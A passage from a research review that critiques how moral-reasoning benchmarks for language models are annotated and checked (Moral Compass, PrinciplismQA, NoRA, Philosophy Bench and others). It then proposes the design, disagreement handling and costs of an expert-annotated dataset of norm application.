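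They also used the annotations to train a small classifier to grade new reasoning. On test items, it matched the annotators 75 per cent of the time for each step. Several models then scored above 95 per cent on the second step. With that classifier error rate, it is hard to tell whether these scores reflect good reasoning or a classifier that accepts weak reasoning.

Aijaz, Batra and colleagues relied on models much more heavily in *Moral Compass* (IJCAI 2025). They gathered 13,576 posts from 28 Reddit forums and had a language model identify the action in each, its consequences, the intention behind it, and the principles it upheld and violated, then judge whether it was right, wrong or grey. These labels nominally cover more layers than those in almost any other dataset.

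Eight ethicists checked 32 of the cases, or 0.24 per cent, by rating how far they agreed with the model's output. Aijaz and colleagues report that the ethicists agreed relatively well, and say that checking every case by hand is "time-consuming and expensive". Even if the ethicists had found no errors in 32 randomly chosen cases, the true error rate could be as high as 9 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent interval), or about 1,200 cases. Like MoReBench's reviewers, the ethicists started from an existing draft, so they could easily have missed what it omitted.

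Checking single cases can't correct a mistake in the categories. The dataset represents deontology by the agent's intentions and virtue ethics by the principles an act upholds or violates. Most textbooks do roughly the opposite, linking deontology to duties and rules and virtue ethics to character and motive, so using these columns as labels for what each theory implies would give some odd results.

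### What a written code settles

Professional ethics seems to be an easier source of reference answers, because its norms are already written down. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), researchers at Fudan University derived 986 questions from 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics. When a question comes from a particular article, that article fills in the "norm engaged" row of its label. The researchers could therefore test how well models cited the source of the rules they relied on, which verdicts can't show, and all eight models did poorly.

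Written rules also reduce the expertise that annotators need. A careful undergraduate can check an answer against a regulation, but few people would rely on one to decide what Kant's principles imply. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026) describes a benchmark grounded in ethical and regulatory sources, for which the team recruited six undergraduates aged 18 to 20 with basic training in medicine and ethics.

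The same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on feedback from evaluators. After five rounds, it beat a 671-billion-parameter commercial model by more than 10 per cent on the team's own measure. The result is encouraging for a hospital that wants a model to follow its rules, but it is weak evidence of better moral reasoning, because the small model was trained for this standard and the large one presumably was not.

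Using a professional code narrows the question, because the reference answer is then only what that code requires. Codes also differ, as the GMC's guidance and the lawyers' rules seem to in the bus case, and neither of these covers what a friend should do.

A professional code also leaves some judgments to the practitioner. The GMC's code, for example, leaves the doctor to judge how dangerous a patient's driving is. If builders write questions from one article at a time, the questions will probably test clear instances of each article and are less likely to test borderline cases or conflicts between articles.

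*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on broad principles instead of detailed rules. Under principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made popular in medicine, doctors should respect patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good and act justly. The benchmark has 2,182 multiple-choice questions from medical-ethics textbooks and 1,466 open questions from cases in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, which publishes an expert commentary with each case. Language models extracted the points that a good answer should make, 4.4 per case on average. Four practising physicians and eight medical postgraduates checked the material.

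After checking about 2,500 draft multiple-choice questions, Hong and colleagues revised 393 and deleted 318, or 28 per cent altogether. Only 2.8 per cent of the 6,692 points from the commentaries needed revision. Reviewers disagreed about 274 of these points, which Hong and colleagues report as 95.9 per cent consistency.

That agreement rate is weak evidence of reliability, because the reviewers accepted nearly every point. If each reviewer accepted 97 per cent of the points, which would fit the revision rate, two reviewers would agree on 94.2 per cent by chance, and kappa would be about 0.3. The reviewers may well have been right to accept so many, but their agreement is little evidence that they would have identified the same faulty points.

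Principlism doesn't rank its four principles, and 58 per cent of the open questions involve more than one. In one example, a hospital could either discharge a patient or restrain him, and Hong and colleagues regard both as clinically valid. The rubric sensibly gives credit for noticing that the patient's autonomy conflicts with his welfare and for comparing the two options, but it again labels the considerations without specifying how they combine. A list of principles also doesn't include facts such as whether the patient understands what will happen if he leaves. An experienced clinical ethicist would want to know this, because a patient who doesn't understand has a much weaker claim to decide for himself.

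### What one video clip takes

All of these cases are written descriptions, so the writer has already chosen which facts to include. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses first-person video instead. An annotator watches about five seconds leading up to a decision, such as what to do next while mowing a lawn, and records the visible facts, the reasons those facts give, and the actions those reasons support. The instructions require this order so that annotators don't choose an action first and justify it afterwards. Several actions can count as reasonable. On average, a clip has 7.0 facts, 5.3 reasons and 3.3 actions.

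One clip takes 30 to 45 minutes, so the 190 clips in the main set took roughly 95 to 143 hours before anyone checked them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar recalls that the work needed many people from across his lab. He writes that good video data is very hard to get and that it is "even harder to get good quality labels".

Two people independently annotated 20 of the clips. They agreed more on reasons (0.91), facts (0.82) and possible actions (0.81) than on which action to choose (0.61). (A simple share of 20 clips would be a multiple of 0.05, so these must be some other measure of agreement.) This supports the idea that people agree about considerations more readily than about verdicts. However, 20 clips is a small sample, and members of one lab working from the same instructions probably agree more than strangers would.

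Li and colleagues acknowledge that the references are also incomplete. They asked three other people what they would do in 30 of the clips. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the annotated actions, these people's choices averaged 0.257, while 12 models asked for an action scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on the full set. The team warns against using these scores to judge whether people or models do better. The scores are probably low because many actions are sensible in a given situation, and a list of three or four omits most of them.

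The overall score has a similar weakness, because an answer can score well while giving the wrong reasons. The score is the cube root of *A* × *F* × *S*, where *A* measures how well the answer recovers the annotated actions, *F* does the same for the facts, and *S* measures whether the answer attaches the right facts and reasons to each action. As a check, Li and colleagues kept the annotated actions and facts but swapped in the wrong reasons, and the result still scored 0.83. If *A* and *F* were close to 1, *S* must have fallen to about 0.57, since 0.83 cubed is 0.57. The overall score of 0.83 is more than twice the 0.385 reached by GPT-5.2, the highest-scoring of the 12 models tested.

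Many of the norms in these clips aren't moral ones. In the lawn case, the preferred action is to keep mowing the current strip, and an alternative is to slow down near an edge. This is useful for a household robot, but a moral norm would apply only if, say, a child ran onto the grass.

The table compares the attempts for which people checked at least some of the labels.

| Dataset | Source of the answers | What a label records | Who checked it | What it leaves out |
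|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kierans and colleagues | Encyclopedia articles | Premises and conclusion of a general argument | One annotator | Particular cases |
| Du and colleagues | Commentaries on two ethics websites | Key factors, theory and proposed resolution | One expert opinion per case | A second opinion |
| Galatolo and colleagues | Model drafts | A precept, and whether a consequence satisfies it | Pool of eight graduates | Which precept gives way |
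| Aijaz and colleagues | Model labels for Reddit posts | Consequences, intention, principles and verdict | Eight ethicists, on 32 of 13,576 cases | Expert checks on the other cases |
| Hong and colleagues | Textbooks and journal commentaries | The correct option, or the points a good answer makes | Twelve doctors and medical postgraduates | How the principles combine |
| Li and colleagues | Annotators' own analysis of video | Facts, reasons and reasonable actions | Two annotators each for 20 of 190 clips | Which considerations lost, and why |

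The larger datasets depend on people reviewing drafts, which is much faster than writing labels. Two reviewers can accept or reject thousands of short points, whereas an annotator writing from scratch finishes one or two video clips an hour. But reviewers mostly remove bad material. Kierans and colleagues say this of their own pilot, in which a single model proposed every argument and the review added no new perspectives.

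None of the six schemes has a field for defeaters. Li and colleagues come nearest, because they told annotators to count an action as reasonable only if no stronger consideration defeated the reasons for it. Annotators had to consider defeaters to follow this rule, but their labels list only the actions they judged reasonable.

### Majority votes by models

Other projects replace the expert with a group of models. Philosophy Bench, by Benedict Brady, tests models on 100 everyday scenarios, such as one in which a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, three models (Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) vote on whether each response leans towards duties or outcomes. In the spring 2026 tests, Opus 4.7 complied with 24 per cent of requests that would violate a deontological principle.

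Voting improves accuracy if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). That falls to 80 per cent if they all err on the same cases, and their unanimous votes make the result look more reliable than it is. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes. The three judges also come from the model families under test, and at least two of them, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were test subjects.

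Three models can probably tell whether a response complied with a request, but they are less reliable when they infer a moral theory from it. In another scenario, a doctor wants to enrol a minor in a cancer study by bypassing the protocol. A deontologist might refuse because this breaks a rule that protects patients, and a consequentialist because it could harm the child and ruin the study. If the judges count every refusal as deontological, the benchmark will overcount deontologists.

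### Consistency without an answer key

The moral-sensitivity test by Kilov and colleagues adds irrelevant material to 1,000 cases and uses no judges. Like the experiments on the order of cases, it can expose mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer. Suppose each case has one correct verdict, which an irrelevant addition does not change. If a model gives different verdicts on the two versions, at least one must be wrong. A model that changes its verdict on 20 per cent of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 10 per cent of its answers.

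There is no matching upper limit on errors, because a model that never changes its verdict could be right every time or wrong every time. If a case has several acceptable verdicts, the lower limit fails too, because both of a model's conflicting answers might be acceptable. An inconsistent model is still unpredictable, which is a fault in an adviser, but it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Kilov and colleagues compare lists of morally relevant features instead of verdicts. GPT-5.4 generated the cases to cover combinations of moral foundations in four areas of life, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. A separate program converted each listed feature into numbers that represent its meaning, found the closest match in the list for the other version of the case, and averaged the similarity scores, where 1 means identical.

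The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. As a baseline, the team compared answers to unrelated cases, which averaged 0.61. A very small model with 0.5 billion parameters often scored near or below that level, so the test can detect a model that loses track of the case. But beating this baseline is a weak standard, and a stricter one would compare two sets of answers to the same case without distractions.

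Averaging can also hide the loss of the feature that decides a case. Suppose a model lists five features of the bus case: the promise, the friend's job, his trust in you, the employer's question and the danger to the children, which decides the case. After a distraction, it repeats the first four exactly but omits the danger. If the closest remaining match for the danger scores 0.6, the average for the original list is (4 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.92, which is higher than any of the eight models' averages.

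The test still needs some expert labels, because someone must confirm that the added details are irrelevant. Two experts checked 30 of the cases with added details and agreed almost completely. Judging whether details are irrelevant is much easier than deciding what the character in the case should do, so the test could grow to 1,000 cases with very little expert time.

Kilov and colleagues accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. A model that gave the same generic list for every case would be perfectly stable. Lazar, one of the team, calls the measure "far from perfect" and suggests using real records of AI agents at work instead. People would review records in which something morally relevant had happened, identify the relevant features, and test whether a model could find them unaided. Those reviewers would supply the kind of reference label that the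 original test was designed to avoid.

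## What an expert-annotated dataset of norm application would require

Researchers have worked out how to get usable labels from lawyers, oncologists and crowd workers, and have tested several of the steps that a dataset of norm application would need. Other steps are still proposals because nobody has tried them on moral cases.

### Whose judgment a label records

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to instruct annotators. They can give their own judgments, so that the dataset works like a survey (descriptive annotation), or apply one standard set out in the guidelines (prescriptive annotation).

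A descriptive instruction for the bus-driver pair would be "Do you personally think you may tell the employer?" If two ethicists disagree about the weekend version, both labels are correct, because each records what that ethicist thinks. A prescriptive instruction would be "Keep a friend's confidence unless silence exposes others to a risk of death or serious injury. Under this rule, may you tell the employer?" If the ethicists disagree under this instruction, somebody misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap.

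Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by having three groups of 20 people label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement within each group using a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their kappa was 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and their kappa was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15.

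So a short definition didn't help. An ethicist who gets a one-line summary of Kantianism will probably fall back on her own reading of Kant, or on her own moral views. The 0.78 is encouraging, but it shows only that people can follow detailed guidelines, and those guidelines might define hate speech poorly.

Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets whose builders don't choose between capturing a range of beliefs and applying one belief consistently do neither. Builders could avoid this by asking each expert what she thinks is permissible and what a written version of a named theory implies, then storing the two answers separately. The second answer is more useful in a small project, because five ethicists can't represent the range of beliefs in their profession. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item.

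### Choosing the cases and the people

Kierans and colleagues want expert data to cover three levels of competence: recognising the relevant norms, applying them in straightforward cases, and resolving conflicts between them. Such a dataset needs ordinary cases from real life and clear cases, as well as the contested ones that fill most collections of dilemmas. Nobody has established the right mix. A team building the dataset could start with equal numbers of each kind and adjust them after a pilot, since some cases that look clear to the person who wrote them will turn out to be contested.

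Each case should come with at least one variant that differs in a single fact. The change should affect the verdict in some variants (he drinks only at weekends) but not in others (the bus is green). If it always did, annotators would learn to reverse their verdict whenever they recognised a case. Variants that reverse the verdict also keep the numbers of "permissible" and "impermissible" labels roughly equal, which makes kappa easier to interpret. Companies already buy something similar. *PhD Student / Graduate*, a job advertisement from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, lists writing "subtle prompt variations" among the duties.

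The panel should include consequentialists, Kantians, virtue ethicists, care ethicists and contractualists, along with people who know the practices in the cases, such as doctors and transport managers. Selecting experts by academic prestige would narrow the panel. Handshake's *Philosophy Expert* (2026), another advertisement, asks for at least one article on moral philosophy in a leading journal such as *Ethics* or *Mind*. This requirement would select people who are skilled at argument, but hardly any with experience managing bus drivers.

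Experts for *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, had to pass an exam in their field and then a trial annotation, which a senior annotator reviewed. The same screening would be risky for moral verdicts, because a senior annotator who is a Kantian might reject good annotators who are utilitarians. A safer exam would test skills that people of any moral school can check, such as noticing that a case about a friend who drank doesn't say how much, or working out what a stated rule implies.

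The ethicists would then need training on a common list of norms and defeaters, including how to mark that a promise had no force from the start. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist gave four oncologists similar training on the questions, the answer format and the criteria for abstaining. The ethicists should also be able to propose entries that aren't on the list, because otherwise a particularist or a care ethicist would have to use other people's categories.

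Researchers seldom describe how they train annotators, so it is hard to know how much training helps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent of tasks but their training for only 18.7 per cent, and released the guidelines for 34.1 per cent. Some teams probably trained their annotators without reporting it.

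### Label first, discuss later

Each expert should fill in every layer of the bus-driver table alone before seeing anyone else's answers. In the myeloma study, which used a similar procedure, researchers randomly assigned each patient to two oncologists, let the oncologists abstain when the records didn't support an answer, and showed them no model output.

Annotators can settle many disagreements by discussing them after labelling. For *Hype or not?* (2025), three researchers judged whether adjectives in biomedical writing were promotional. They initially disagreed on 119 of 550 samples, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.78, and then resolved most of the disagreements through discussion. One annotator had gone against the guideline by looking for situations in which hyperbole was justified. Philosophers can be expected to look for such justifications at least as often, even when a guideline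 tells them not to.

The three researchers were at different career stages, and one was a professor, so some of the agreement could have been deference. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a method that reduces this risk. For each of 500 sentence pairs, four annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from the other and explained their labels. The same four then judged whether the explanation made sense for the label in all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, including their own, without seeing names. They didn't have to agree on one answer. Their judgments could then separate errors, where the explanation was bad, from real variation, where different labels for the same item had good explanations.

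Of the steps a moral dataset could borrow, this is the best tested, but the question needs one change. A Kantian asked whether a utilitarian's explanation "makes sense" may reject it because she rejects utilitarianism. She should instead judge whether the explanation supports the label under the theory its writer was applying.

Direct comparison may work better than scoring for ranking whole justifications by quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored answers against a rubric and also compared them in pairs. The comparisons favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9 per cent of the time, against 54.2 per cent for the rubric scores and 50 per cent for guessing, and they took less than half as long as scoring. However, a lawyer's preference between two answers doesn't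 show which rule the lawyer thought an answer got wrong, so comparisons can't replace the labels.

Many projects finish by forcing a consensus. Kunilovskaya and colleagues built a reference set from papers that two people had labelled independently. The annotators discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. They kept 41 of the 61 papers, excluding some that were too complex and those where the number of tasks was still unsettled after a third annotation. This was sensible for their purpose, but a moral dataset built this way would lose contested cases, much as ETHICS did. An adjudicator should correct slips and repair unclear cases, then keep the remaining disagreement in the data, along with the reasons for it.

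### Why two experts disagree

The adjudicator has to know what kind of disagreement she is looking at. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier research, identifies five sources of annotation problems: annotator error, ambiguous instructions, too little information in the data, subjectivity, and annotators from the wrong population. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives examples of the second and third. In "Berlin decided", annotators may mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation unless the instructions cover such cases. Whether a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the text.

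*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), which studies legal experts' explanations of case outcomes, observes that lists of reasons for annotator disagreement overlap in their broad categories, but their finer categories depend on the task. For moral cases, "subjectivity" is too broad a category, because disagreements about moral theory need different treatment from disagreements about how much weight to give a consideration.

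| Cause | Example from the bus case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator misses that the employer has asked | Return the label to its author |
| Ambiguous wording | One annotator thinks "telling" includes an anonymous hint | Rewrite the question and relabel the case |
| Missing facts | The case doesn't say how much he drank on Sunday night | Add the amount, or make two cases |
| Different theories | A utilitarian counts a small risk that a Kantian thinks can't release you from a promise | Store a label for each theory |
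| Different weights | Both accept that danger can outweigh the promise, but at different levels of risk | Record each threshold and keep both labels |

When experts disagree about a case, it is easy to confuse weighing the norms differently with disagreeing about the facts. Suppose one ethicist would keep the Sunday drinker's secret and another would tell. The adjudicator could ask each of them how likely a serious accident is and how likely it would have to be before they told. If both would tell at one in 1,000, but one puts the risk at one in 10,000 and the other at one in 500, they agree about the norm and need a doctor or a road-safety expert. If they agree on the risk but not on the threshold, more facts about the drinking won't resolve their disagreement.

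The annotators can do much of the sorting themselves. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, classified their own disagreements and found that many were between answers that were both correct. They had initially given identical answers on 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but legitimate readings of a comment. People may be too polite to call a colleague's label an error, so an anonymous version of this classification would be more convincing.

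### One label, a distribution or a model of the annotators

A majority label is adequate when a question has one answer and experts only occasionally get it wrong, such as whether the case description states that the employer asked. When experts disagree for philosophical reasons, a majority label is misleading because it omits the minority's reasons and can combine annotation layers in a way that no expert would.

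Recording the distribution of expert answers preserves minority views, but the percentages look more precise than they are. If three of five ethicists say you may tell, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of similar ethicists who would agree runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. The share also depends on who is recruited. A panel of three utilitarians and two Kantians may split 60 to 40 on case after case because the dataset's builder hired them in that proportion.

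A third method estimates how reliable each annotator is. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied it to more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, who had marked which moral foundations appear in over 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. They object that strict majority voting keeps only the less ambiguous cases, and they also wanted to avoid the opposite rule, which counts a foundation as present if a single annotator marks it. Their model is a variant of one by Dawid and Skene:

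Pr(*z* = *k*) ∝ π(*k*) × ∏ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ)

Here *z* is the true label of a text, π(*k*) is how common label *k* is, *y*ⱼ is annotator *j*'s answer, and θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ) is the probability that this annotator gives that answer when the true label is *k*. The symbol ∏ means multiplying these probabilities across all annotators. The computer estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together, starting from the weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

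Weighting annotators by their accuracy works well when some are more careful than others. Suppose two careless annotators, each right 55 per cent of the time, report that the friend is sober whenever he drives, and one careful annotator, right 95 per cent of the time, reports that he isn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the careful annotator is right, even though she is outvoted.

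The same arithmetic is misleading when annotators hold different moral theories. The model assumes that every case has one true label, and it estimates each annotator's reliability largely from how often they agree with the others. With three utilitarians and two Kantians, it could easily rate the utilitarians as 90 per cent accurate and the Kantians as 60 per cent. When the panel then splits three to two along those lines, the odds for the utilitarian verdict are 9³ × (0.4/0.6)² = 324 to 1, so the model assigns that label 99.7 per cent confidence even though the split reflects an old philosophical dispute.

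Skorski and Landowska also used their method to compare people with three language models from 2024 and 2025. The average person missed 52.7 per cent of the moral foundations estimated to be present, and the models missed 19.4 per cent. The models' false-alarm rate was somewhat higher (16.1 per cent, against 10.1 for people). But the news passages had only about 1.3 human annotations each, and the researchers added the language model under test as one more annotator. It therefore supplied more than 40 per cent of the labels used to estimate the truth for those passages, so its error rates there were measured partly against its own labels.

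The labels record values. One Reddit comment condemns a therapist for talking to a patient's wife and adds that "being friends with his wife is no excuse". The comment applies a norm of confidentiality and rejects a possible defeater, the therapist's friendship with the wife. A dataset of norm application should capture both. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the comment with all five moral foundations, but those labels don't record that friendship fails as an excuse.

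For moral cases, builders should keep every expert's labels and combine them only where the experts are answering the same question. They can reasonably use a reliability model to combine labels about facts stated in the case, and perhaps about what a fully written rule implies, but they should keep verdicts under different moral theories separate.

### Hours and pay

If five experts each spent 45 minutes on each of 1,000 cases, the work would take 3,750 hours and cost $375,000 at $100 an hour. The table shows how the total grows.

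| Design | Hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, five experts | 3,750 | $375,000 |
| The same, with one variant per case at 15 minutes each | 5,000 | $500,000 |
| The same, with one variant per case at 45 minutes each | 7,500 | $750,000 |
| 1,000 cases under five theories, five experts for each theory | 18,750 | $1,875,000 |
| Five theories and one full-length variant per case | 37,500 | $3,750,000 |

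Using three versions of each theory would triple the last figure to $11.25 million. The anonymous second round would add less than the theories do, about $83,000. With five explanations per case and five judges, it would need 25,000 judgments, or about 833 hours at two minutes each. The table excludes the cost of training, adjudication, software and case writers.

The 45-minute figure is a guess. It matches the upper end of the time Li and colleagues' annotators needed for a short video clip, but experts on *ProfBench* (2025) spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing the task and its 15 to 60 criteria and marking answers. Experts' forecasts aren't reliable either. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office work, people who hadn't written the tasks averaged 1.37 hours per task on 96 of them, against a forecast of 1.70. A pilot of 20 or 30 moral cases would give a better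 estimate than any of these.

Published pay rates suggest that $100 an hour is generous for philosophers. Mercor's advertisement *Professor of Philosophy* offers a PhD or doctoral candidate $25 to $60 an hour to write and check questions, and its advertisement for humanities PhDs offers $40 to $45. At $25 to $60, the basic design would cost between about $94,000 and $225,000. Handshake pays graduate students and postdocs, typically scientists, $65 to $80 an hour, according to Howard University's *Graduate Employer of the Month*.

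A panel that includes doctors and lawyers would cost well above the philosophers' rate. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median advertised rate for medical and nursing work at $180 an hour on the best-paying platform and $37 on the worst. Advertised pay presumably excludes the platform's own fee. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour if they came through a data company and $1,000 if they came through partner firms. At those rates, the study's 30 tasks were worth about $48,500, or $1,600 each, compared with $375 per case for the basic moral design.

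Builders can save money by having two experts from different traditions label each case first and adding three more only if the two disagree. If the first two agree on 600 of the 1,000 cases, the project needs 3,200 labels instead of 5,000 and costs $240,000. Two experts will sometimes agree by luck or share a mistake, so a random sample of the agreed cases should still go to the full panel.

These sums are large for a university department but small for the AI industry. Mercor claims on its website that it pays experts about $2 million a day (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, the basic design would cost less than Mercor pays experts in five hours.

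Companies may already own some of the missing data. Yang and colleagues note that expert-assessed legal benchmarks often come from industry and mostly remain restricted. Handshake has advertised for published moral philosophers, which suggests that somebody is paying for similar judgments in ethics, but the advertisement doesn't show whether the philosophers label norms or only rate answers.

### Models as drafters and critics

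Labelling with a model costs far less than labelling by hand. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that labelling 72 annotation tasks by hand took about €6,300 of staff time, or €88 per task. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro label 2,667 tasks cost €8,300, or about €3 each. The model gave the same answer as an individual human annotator 74.8 per cent of the time, while two humans agreed 79.2 per cent of the time. After correction for chance (Krippendorff's alpha), agreement was slightly higher between model and human (0.602) than between humans (0.585). But the task was to find what a paper says about its annotators, and an annotator can't decide whether a danger cancels a promise by finding a sentence in a text.

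Some teams let a model write the first draft of the labels. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), the instructions for drafting clinical labels describe the result as "provisional input for clinician review". *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) is stricter, using software to reject any annotation with a claim that isn't tied to a passage in the source. A moral dataset could use the same check for the features layer, so that nobody can label a fact that the case doesn't contain.

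That rule catches invented entries but not missing ones. A draft for the bus case may list the promise, the friend's job and the employer's question, all of which have sources, and a hurried ethicist may not notice that it omits the children. She may also accept the draft's norm because it is reasonable, even though she would have chosen a different one. This anchoring makes experts agree more, so it could be the reason for a higher kappa.

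How often reviewers ask for changes doesn't measure how much they are anchored by the drafts. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, experts made 3,842 recommendations about 32,274 scoring criteria, roughly one for every eight. Reviewers for *ProfBench* marked 41.4 per cent of criteria as needing improvement. The gap could come from differences in draft quality, reviewer strictness or instructions.

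Dataset builders could measure how much a model's draft anchors experts. For each of 200 cases, they would randomly assign one expert to label with a model's draft and another to label without one. They would remove a decisive fact from some of the drafts. If experts who see those drafts mention the missing fact less often than experts who don't, the drafts are making the labels worse. At 45 minutes per label, the experiment would take 300 hours and cost $30,000, less than a tenth of the basic budget. Until someone runs it, experts should label each case before seeing a model's draft.

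A model is probably more useful as a critic after the experts have labelled the cases independently. It could point out that nobody mentioned the driver's access to treatment, and each expert could accept or reject the point. The dataset would keep both versions of her label. Skorski and Landowska provide some support for this approach. An independent expert reviewed posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and agreed with the models in most cases. The check covered only posts of this kind, so it couldn't show what the models missed.

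Blind spots that models share are harder to deal with. If one family of models writes the cases, criticises the labels and later marks the answers, a consideration that all of them miss may never enter the dataset. Using models from different developers helps only if they miss different things. It would be safer to have people write some of the cases from experience and to have some experts work without a model critic throughout.

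### Keeping items private and revising labels

If builders keep some cases private, as Chiu and colleagues did, they must keep or release both cases in a pair together. Training a model on the drunk driver case and its label would make the label for the weekend version much easier to predict. Private labels are also harder for outsiders to criticise, so the builders should publish the full guidelines and a few hundred complete examples, and let outside ethicists inspect the rest under an agreement.

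New experts can find problems that careful review has missed. When new experts carried out a fifth of the tasks in *APEX-Agents*, they found a minor problem in 10 per cent of those, and the team applied the fixes to the remaining tasks as well. Having one new ethicist label 200 of the 1,000 moral cases without seeing the existing labels would take 150 hours and cost $15,000.

Ethicists will also revise their norms, as the padded timesheets case might lead them to, so each label should record the version of the norm its author used, the date, and the reason for any change. *OfficeTown* links experts' proposed edits to the relevant task and criterion, and states that later adaptations don't count as a new round of human review. A moral dataset needs the same rule, so a label that a model or an editor has altered should not count as an expert label until an expert has checked it.

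Evaluators should rescore earlier models on the revised labels. Otherwise a new model may seem to reason better than an old one only because the labels have improved.
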